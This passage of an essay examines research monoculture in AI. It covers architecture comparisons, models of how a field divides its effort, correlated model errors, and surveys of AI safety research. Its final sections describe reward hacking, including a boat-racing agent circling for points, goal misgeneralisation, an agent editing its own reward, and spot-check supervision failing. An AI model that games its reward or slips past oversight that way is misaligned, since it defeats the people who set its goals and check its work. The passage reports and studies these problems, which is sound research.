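Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, offers what he considers a stronger version of the argument. He expects a powerful new approach to appear first in a weaker and less efficient form, which developers could combine with language models. The approach would then need time and a lot of computing power to reach and pass human ability, as happened in Go. Greenblatt leaves open whether a better design than language models exists, but he thinks one would probably show partial successes first, and researchers would notice them.

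The disagreement is about whether a partly built brain-like design would be useful. Byrnes thinks that until it was nearly finished, it would do nothing impressive that existing AI can't already do. Another participant replied that evolution built the brain through small changes, each of them useful, so some of its parts should help on their own. A third objected that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

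World models have had a few partial successes of the kind Greenblatt expects. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before. That is a reason to keep funding the approach, but not evidence that it would beat language models at their own tasks.

### Comparisons at equal compute

The most direct way to separate merit from lock-in is to give two designs the same computation and data and see which does better. Researchers have come close to this for architectures, and their results show that the transformer replaced its predecessor, a recurrent network called the LSTM, largely on merit. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared the two at equal numbers of parameters. They did about equally well on the first words of a text, but LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens,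 while transformers kept making use of earlier material.

The standard transformer does less well against newer designs. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. Pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from their input. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. Several developers have since adopted hybrids, while MiniMax tried linear attention and then returned to full attention. At least in architecture, labs seem willing to change when the results justify it.

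Comparisons of training methods are rarer, and in two of them imitating people did worse. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues trained one network on expert games and another with the same architecture by self-play. The network trained on expert games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network beat it within 24 hours of training. In *VL-JEPA* (2025), Chen and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, trained a model to predict an abstract representation of a text instead of its tokens. It did better than a standard model that had the same image encoder and training data but twice as many trainable parameters. These results may not extend to planning agents, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and VL-JEPA interprets images and video rather than carrying out long tasks.

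No one seems to have published an experiment comparing a language-model agent with an agent trained from scratch or a world-model planner on the same office or programming tasks at equal compute. Such a test would be hard to make fair. A language model has already learned from centuries of human writing, and researchers would have to decide whether its rival may use the same text. Allowing this could make the rival partly a language model, while forbidding it would mean the test mostly measured how valuable the text is.

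Two new start-ups, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, may provide evidence sooner. Both are well funded and have no language-model business to protect, so if they end up pretraining on large amounts of text anyway, that will be good evidence that language models won on merit. If one of them solves problems that language models can't, with a small fraction of the computation, that will raise the question of why the larger labs didn't try its approach first.

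## What research monoculture is and when it does harm

Even if the labs chose language models on merit, they may still be putting too much effort into them. The hundredth researcher on a good approach may add less than the first researcher on a worse one, so researchers can be right about which approach is best and still have too many people working on it.

A field becomes a research monoculture when it concentrates its people, money and methods on one approach and leaves others largely untested. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. If researchers drop the alternatives only after testing them thoroughly, the field has reached a consensus instead. Today's labs have tested some alternatives more thoroughly than others. OpenAI gave game-playing RL a serious trial, but nobody appears to have spent as much on a brain-like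 design as on a leading language model.

### Paradigms, standards and monopolies

The historian Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares, and from which its members learn what counts as good work. Unlike a paradigm, which shapes what scientists believe, a monoculture is about what they work on. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) discusses this difference between believing a theory and pursuing it. A field could be a monoculture even if it were full of people who doubted the approach they were pursuing. Demis Hassabis, for example, has doubts about language-model agents, but his lab builds them.

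A technical standard is an agreement that lets separately made things work together, which can make variety easier. Steam, diesel and electric trains can all run on the same track gauge, and researchers who use the same programming tools can build very different networks.

Research monoculture is different from market concentration, which means that a few firms have most of the sales. Ten labs can compete fiercely and still form a monoculture if they all train language models with the same recipe. A single lab that employed every AI researcher in the country would be a monopoly, but it would not be a monoculture if it ran ten well-funded teams on ten different designs. That variety would be fragile, because the lab's managers could end it with one decision. OpenAI's managers made a decision of this kind on a small scale when they disbanded the robotics team.

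Model monoculture is the wide use of the same or similar models, so that their errors coincide. It can occur without a research monoculture, for example if every hospital buys the same diagnostic program while researchers are testing a dozen others.

It is harder to say how different two projects must be to count as different approaches. Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M2 handle attention differently, but both learned mainly from text. If learning from text turned out to be a dead end, both would fail, so they count as one approach when we judge whether a field has spread its risks.

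Whether AI research is a monoculture also depends on what one counts. Language models feature in only about a fifth of recent conference papers, by keyword count, so academic AI research as a whole is not a monoculture. Spending at the frontier labs is much closer to one.

### How a field should divide its effort

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all choose X-rays. But only guesswork would have succeeded, and they are still working on the problem. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few of them had built models.

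How many people should work on each approach depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose 100 researchers can work on approach A or approach B, and that *n* researchers succeed with probability

q(1 − e^(−n/30))

Here *q* is the chance that an approach would succeed with unlimited effort, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Suppose also that the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
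|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 57.9% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 90 | 10 | 57.0% | 8.5% | 60.7% |
| 70 | 30 | 54.2% | 19.0% | 62.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 48.7% | 24.3% | 61.2% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

Moving 30 people from A to B lowers A's chance of success by less than four percentage points and gives B a 19% chance. The best split, 69 to 31, is only slightly better than 70 to 30. Even a long shot deserves some effort, since moving at least one researcher to B would be worthwhile as long as B's *q* was above about 0.05.

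The gain from splitting is only five percentage points, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the two methods succeed or fail independently. If at most one method can work, as Kitcher assumes, the 70/30 split succeeds 73% of the time, and the best split is about 60/40. If B could succeed only when A did too, the 70/30 split would succeed only 54% of the time, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Variety therefore helps most when the alternatives would fail for different reasons. A second lab whose models have a slightly different attention layer adds little protection, while a lab whose models do not learn from human text could add a lot.

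### Why credit spreads people out and computing brings them together

No central authority assigns a field's researchers to approaches, but self-interest can help spread them out. Kitcher supposes that the researchers all want a prize, and that everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. Each researcher's chance of winning then falls as more people join the same approach, which can make a less popular one more attractive.

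In the example, if all 100 researchers are on A, each has a 0.58% chance of the prize. One who moves to B has a 0.98% chance, so moving is the better choice. People keep moving until the split is 78 to 22, when nobody can gain by switching. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is then 62.5%, almost as high as with the best split. So selfish researchers do better as a group than the high-minded chemists who all picked the best method.

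Michael Strevens used a similar argument to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argues that this rule helps distribute effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. But *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, since the second to reach a result gets little or no credit. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider argue that the rule can also put some scientists at a disadvantage because of the way news spreads among them.

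The argument is weaker for AI companies than for academic scientists because coming second can pay very well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, but Anthropic now has higher revenue. A company that can expect billions of dollars from a good version of its rival's product has less reason to look for an approach nobody else is trying.

Researchers also depend on the labs for models and computing power. A lab gives its staff its best models and thousands of chips, but mostly for work on its own approach. Academics without such a budget can study the language models that labs release, but they have no comparable supply of large world models. Suppose this makes researchers on B a tenth as productive, so that n/30 becomes n/300. The first person to leave A would then have a 0.1% chance of the prize instead of 0.58%, so nobody would leave.

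It also wouldn't help the field if they did. If 30 people moved to B without the computing power they needed, the chance that at least one approach succeeded would fall from 58% to about 55%. Urging researchers to be more adventurous is therefore not enough unless someone also pays for the chips they need.

An approach may also need a minimum number of people before it makes any progress. Kitcher uses a second formula for such cases. If 40 people are enough to realise an approach's full potential, it becomes

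q(3x² − 2x³), where x = n/40

Progress is slow at first, speeds up and then levels off. With everyone on A, each researcher now has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who moves to B alone has about a 0.06% chance, and at least 14 people would have to move together before any of them gained. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to B. The founders of a well-funded AI start-up can do the same. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs can each hire a full team and buy the computing power it needs, which no single researcher could do by resigning from a large lab.

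### How long to keep the alternatives alive

The discussion so far has assumed that researchers know the prospects of both approaches. In practice, they learn about them by trying them, and a field can give up on the better one too early. Zollman (2007) studied this problem with a computer simulation. Each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between an established method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The scientists know only that the new method is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round they try their preferred method 1,000 times, look at their own results and those of their contacts, and update their beliefs.

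If everyone goes back to the established method, nobody collects more data on the new one, so the mistake is permanent. When all the scientists see each other's results, an unlucky run can persuade them all to abandon the new method at the same time. When each sees only two neighbours' results, somebody is more likely to keep using the new method long enough to show that it is better. Zollman concluded that a less connected community can be more reliable, although it takes longer to agree. Unlike the labs in an information cascade, these scientists share their evidence fully, but they can still settle on the worse method.

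The result holds only under some conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with many other settings. With ten scientists, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, fully connected groups found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups in which each scientist had two neighbours always found it but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few fields would accept to avoid an error rate below 1%.

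Limited communication helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found something similar with a different model, where varied ways of searching helped only when the problems were difficult enough. The need for some temporary variety is a more robust finding. Zollman argued in 2010 that a community has to hold different opinions for a while to learn well, and Rosenstock and colleagues found this in all the models they discussed. But the variety should not last forever. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that limited information and extreme opinions together make a community's disagreement too stable.

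Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for premature agreement. There are only about a dozen large developers, and each can afford only a few very large training runs. More secrecy is unlikely to help, since the labs already hide many of their results and have converged anyway. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest a better remedy, which is to have some researchers who are stubborn or exploratory enough to keep testing an option after it has begun to look worse.

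Kitcher gives two historical examples of such people. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. In the 1790s, Joseph Priestley was still defending chemists' old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, which turned out to be wrong. Both men were useful to their fields, because nobody could have known in advance which of them to ignore. Yann LeCun may turn out to be right, like du Toit, or wrong, like Priestley. A field needs only some people like this. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research, because the mavericks make the followers more productive.

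### When models make the same mistakes

Model monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

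If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same errors, and whichever firm chooses second takes the next name on it. If both use recruiters, the second firm gets an independent opinion. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. That firm would do better if its rival used a recruiter too, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore be better off if the algorithm did not exist. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it, but the two together still hire worse people than if both used recruiters.

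The theorem shows that such harm is possible under fairly general conditions, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Different language models might avoid the problem if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different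 companies.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of that difference is reasonable, because employers who judge well should agree about weak applicants.

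Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They started from an existing measure,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, *k* is 0.5. The researchers' own version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident the models are. Among 130 models, similarity increased with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make the mistakes more varied. If so, the new attention designs of the past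 two years may have done little to reduce model monoculture.

### How much depends on the baseline

The expected agreement in these studies comes from assumptions about what independent models would do. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of assumptions can decide the result. Two of the three had worked on the earlier papers about hiring and correlated errors.

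Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. Each has an overall accuracy of 50%, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts 50% agreement. They actually agree 82% of the time, which gives a *k* of 0.64. That makes the models look very similar, although all they share is a high score on the easy questions and a low score on the hard ones.

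When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline and reanalysed both leaderboards, the apparent similarity between models mostly shrank, and in some cases became slightly negative. But this correction can hide a real monoculture, because difficulty can only be judged by which questions models get wrong. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. When the researchers examined only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them almost disappeared, and it came back as they added other companies' models. They could not say whether the leaderboard with 71 models shows a monoculture. They did find some monoculture on the other leaderboard, where models grouped partly by developer.

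### Models that grade other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, and a grader that shares a model's mistakes will mark them correct. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and the grader would get 50 of them wrong too. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the grader will accept 30 of the model's 100 errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, with three wrong options per question, it would accept about 17.

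Kim and colleagues found that model graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family grade written answers. It judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a large Llama model's, from Meta, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders in this study favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

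Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones and found that the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. They caution that these are correlations, and that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

Graders still have this problem despite the criticism by Jo and colleagues. If both models give the same tempting wrong answer to a question, the grader will accept it whether the cause is shared training or the question itself. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the mistakes come from one company's training, a grader from another company will catch many of them. If every language model gets the question wrong, developers need a different kind of check, such as a human expert or a program that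 tests the answer. The 2025 studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents make the same mistakes on long tasks.

### What concentration is good for

Goldfeder and colleagues write that "homogeneity kills research", but they accept that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum. An engineer who makes transformers cheaper to train helps nearly every frontier lab. If the labs used ten unrelated designs, the same work might help only one of them.

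Researchers can also check each other's results more easily when they study the same thing. Jo and colleagues could retest the two 2025 studies because hundreds of models had answered the same questions and the answers were public. If every group had built a different kind of system and designed its own test, the weakness in the baseline would have been much harder to find. A common method partly makes up for the lack of credit for repeating someone else's work by making that work easy.

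Agreeing quickly has value too. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that what keeps a field diverse can do harm when it delays agreement on a successful theory. While doctors disagree about which of two drugs is better, patients keep receiving the worse one. In AI, the harm from delay is harder to judge. Faster agreement brings useful products sooner, but people who think AI is already advancing too fast may not count that as a benefit.

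Relying on a few models does not necessarily make researchers' methods more alike. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent analysed the same data 20 times. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. However, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction on a combined measure of support, probably because they built it from a more uniform set of survey questions. The agents were also choosing among well-known statistical methods, which is much easier than inventing an alternative to language models.

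## What AI safety researchers study

Safety researchers could partly make up for the labs' convergence by studying the kinds of AI that the labs neglect, but most seem to study language models too. The evidence comes from conference papers, staffing estimates and researchers' expectations, and the numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety research.

### Conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning, general AI or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used two DeepSeek models to sort the papers. The first put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was told to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because the second stage could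 remove papers but not recover them. It kept 8,374 papers. The second model then judged whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper and assigned a topic. This left 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The sharpest rise was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, whose share had stayed between 5% and 7%. The table gives the three largest safety topics and some smaller ones.

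| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
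| Agent foundations | Study agents and goals through mathematics and philosophy | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | Look for models that hide their aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could do or assist serious harm | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Limit the harm that an untrustworthy model could do | 2 | 0.1% |

The first three topics account for 72% of safety papers. To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran samples through Gemma 4, a model from a different family. Gemma 4 agreed with the original labels 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage, and 85% of the time on its broad topic group. Agreement was also 85% on whether safety or ethics was a main aim, but chance would have produced about 72%, so the chance-corrected score was only 0.46.

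One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, though different language models often make the same mistakes. Labelling errors could hardly explain a 38-fold rise in safety papers, but the exact share of each topic is less certain.

The 72% figure also measures concentration on topics, not on language models. Silva and Oduro did not record what kind of AI each paper studied, so an interpretability paper on a tiny experimental network counts the same as one on a commercial chatbot.

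However, their definition of safety favours language models. They took it from the frontier labs' safety policies and safety researchers' own agendas, and it covers only highly capable systems. They classified papers on fooling language models as safety, but papers on fooling narrow image classifiers as reliability, and some work on cautious RL as general machine learning.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition of safety. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers it classed as safety. Their own method classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, and 32% as general machine learning. Another survey, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found that safety papers still deal extensively with the exploration and robustness of RL agents. Safety research therefore looks more varied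 under a broader definition.

The definition affects the growth rate too. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. Its categories include discrimination and hate speech, which Silva and Oduro mostly assign to ethics. Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities, and only 8 mention race at all. They acknowledge that this result is partly a consequence of assigning most work on bias to ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race and found that only three described the harm as a safety problem.

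### Agent foundations

Agent foundations research does not assume any particular AI design, so it might remain useful if something replaced language models. Silva and Oduro found that its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

But the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences rose slightly, from six (17.6% of 34) to about eight (0.6% of 1,282). The topic's share fell because other topics grew faster. Interpretability's share also fell, from 56% to 33%, while the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to more than 400. Silva and Oduro mark the 2020 shares as unstable because there were so few papers. Agent foundations still grew more slowly than the conferences themselves, which accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

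Conferences are also a poor place to look for this work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) lists ten pieces of work on agent foundations from a single year, several of them blog posts. Other small topics have the same problem. Silva and Oduro found two control papers in six years, while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on the topic in one year. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, including the long reports accompanying new models in which OpenAI now publishes much of its safety work.

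Staffing is more concerning. The number of people paid to work full-time on agent foundations has roughly halved, although the number of papers has stayed about the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name, had about ten people working on the subject until 2024. After that team closed, the main organisations left were three small ones with about eight staff between them.

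### Staffing

In September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at organisations known for it, roughly twice as many as in 2022. This count covers 68 organisations and relies on rough estimates from their websites. It excludes academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety group, so the true number is probably higher. If growth has continued at about 20% a year, the count would now be more than 700.

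Arb Research estimated staff for individual lines of research, in full-time equivalents. The table gives some of its figures.

| Line of research | Estimated staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Improving models' behaviour through training | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming | more than 100 |
| Safeguards, such as filters on a model's output | more than 100 |
| Tests of what models can do | more than 100 |
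| Monitoring the chain of thought | 10–100 |
| Safety of RL agents | 20–70 |
| Tests for scheming | 30–60 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how concepts form | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 3 |

The first row alone has nearly as many people as the other count's total of 600 for the whole field. Arb Research includes the teams that do the later stages of training at most labs, whereas that count includes only 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it is hard to say how much of this work is safety research. Arb Research itself says only that there are more than 500 such people "in some sense".

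These estimates are rough because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, also complained that the company's entry listed papers under invented titles, which have since been corrected. But the largest differences are too big for these problems to explain. The highest estimate for natural abstractions is a tenth of the lowest estimate for reverse engineering.

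All this safety research is small compared with the labs themselves. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at one of the five large American developers it compares, and less than 3% at the other four.

Safety papers at conferences increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while staff at safety organisations grew by perhaps 45%. Most of the new papers probably came from other machine-learning researchers who had taken up safety topics, although existing staff may also have published more. Many of the researchers who took up safety would already have been working on language models.

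### What researchers expect

Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like design to replace language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that "probably >95%" of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them would agree, if asked directly, that AI might change in important ways before then, but that they answer every other question as if it won't.

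The estimate rests mostly on Byrnes's impression of the field. Byrnes says that nearly everyone at a series of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, belongs to this group. Byrnes also scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work, before finding one that was neither about today's language models nor based on the assumption that they would scale to superintelligence. If 86% of all posts were about these models or made that assumption, a run of 20 would still happen about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with a much larger minority outside this group than Byrnes suggests, and it comes from a sample of posts rather than people.

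Interviews show more disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected something not radically different from the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. The interviewer sought out people with varied opinions, which may have exaggerated the disagreement. The interviews also took place before reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026, which have probably persuaded some of the doubters.

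Two of the seven thought safety researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely these models were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can yet examine a system from some future paradigm. Kitcher's distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it implies that counts of papers cannot show what the field believes.

### Did the labs' convergence cause this?

The labs can influence safety research most directly by employing the people who do it. A safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI has to make the company's next language model fit for release. If DeepMind still built mainly game-playing agents, its safety team would presumably study those instead.

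Earlier safety research fits this explanation. Roytburg and Miller trace much of today's work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, when DeepMind and OpenAI were training agents to play games. One of its five problems was safe exploration, or how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing damage, which is a more obvious worry for an RL agent than for a chatbot.

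But the labs employ only part of the field, and researchers elsewhere make many of the same choices. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies with 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on bias to the universities, which suggests that employers influence what researchers study. Yet only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as misinformation or mistakes in medicine and finance. Academics neglected these problems almost as much as the companies did, even though they were free of the companies' commercial interests.

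Strauss and colleagues found most of their papers by searching for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so their data cannot show whether researchers neglected other designs. The data do show that the labs influence outside researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more total citations for their safety papers than any university in the sample.

Universities may neglect these problems because they lack the data. Companies keep records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely see. But outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model, or download an open one and examine its internals. Of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample, 38% analysed a model's internals and 21% designed attacks, but less than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. Researchers are also more likely to study language models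 than world-model planners, because they have no large planner of that kind to download.

Work on language models is also easier to publish. Each release gives researchers another model to attack, and they can report the result as a score. Automated metrics appeared in 94% of the safety papers. Someone working on a theory of agents may spend years without producing a number that reviewers can compare with earlier work. Arb Research admits that its own review mostly covers "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about. This preference for legible work would exist whatever the labs built, but it now favors language models because they are the most capable systems that anyone can test cheaply.

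The role of funders is harder to judge because Arb Research did not add up who pays for what. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports a lot of research on language models and paid for Arb Research's review. It also supports the learning-theoretic agenda, so it does not limit its funding to language models. Without totals, nobody can tell whether such grants are a serious attempt at variety or a small exception.

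Silva and Oduro argue that the labs also influence funding through their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities that would require a lab to add safeguards. They say the frameworks determine which evaluations developers build, and that those evaluations affect which research can get funded and published. They do not test this claim, and their own data fit it poorly. The frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers cover dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, control or scheming. More of this work appears in company reports, but the frameworks have not drawn much conference research to these subjects.

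Safety researchers may also simply be studying the AI that exists. They can think flaws in widely used systems deserve attention without any pressure from a lab or a funder. Byrnes's scroll through the Alignment Forum is some evidence for this. Most of the posts Byrnes saw were about language models, even though posting there requires neither peer review nor a job at a lab. Some of the people posting may have worked for labs or hoped to, however.

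The number of safety papers more than tripled in the year after ChatGPT's first anniversary. One would expect that growth whether researchers were following jobs, access, easy publications or a sensible concern about chatbots, so its timing does not show what motivated them.

Even if safety researchers study language models only because those are the most capable systems available, the labs' convergence still shaped their research. Language models are the most capable systems because the labs chose to build them. If DeepMind had stayed with game-playing agents and OpenAI with robots, researchers would have had several kinds of advanced AI to study.

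The explanations suggest different remedies. If researchers feel pushed towards language models, grants and jobs that do not depend on the labs should lead some of them to study other designs. If they instead prefer to work on systems they can test, they will also need working prototypes of those designs. Without prototypes, independent grants might mostly pay for more research on language models.

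## Safety problems that receive less attention

In the 2010s, AI safety researchers worried about several problems that language models later seemed to avoid. Most of these arise when a system learns mainly from rewards or plans by searching through predictions, so they would matter again if labs went back to such designs. A few have already returned, because labs now train language models with much more reinforcement learning.

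### Rewards with loopholes

An RL agent may find a way to earn reward that its programmers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's Universe software. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also race well.

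In a boat-racing game, an agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, without finishing the race.

Programmers can close a loophole like this once they have seen it, but if the first exploit does serious damage, they need to have anticipated it. Clark and Amodei suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations or feedback instead of a hand-written score. Developers of language models do both, which is largely why the problem came to seem outdated. For example, a model trained on thousands of accounts of boat races has learned what "win the race" means.

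### Goals that shift

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, one that matches the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Until then, the agent had appeared to work correctly.

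Researchers still study goal generalisation in small RL agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used over 100 training pipelines to train agents on one or more tasks in sequence, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

Language models make the problem easier to manage because their parameters stay fixed after release, so a developer can test a model and expect the results to apply to the copy customers use. A system that kept learning after release would gradually change. Steven Byrnes treats this as a separate danger in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Such a system would try new ideas, keep those that worked and build on them, as scientists do. It could have good intentions when its developers tested it and lose them later, as it discovered options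 nobody had tested.

Supervision would also be harder. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A weaker but trustworthy AI checks one in a thousand of its decisions. To judge even one of them, the checker would have to learn most of what the first AI had learned in those six months, so a spot check would take almost as much work as redoing the whole project.

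Continual learning can correct mistakes too. If the coin agent had kept learning after the coin moved, it would have stopped earning reward for running to the end and changed its behaviour. Byrnes therefore thinks goal misgeneralisation matters for such systems mainly in two situations. In the first, the agent does something that cannot be undone, such as editing its own reward function. In the second, the agent avoids trying something, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to start wanting it.

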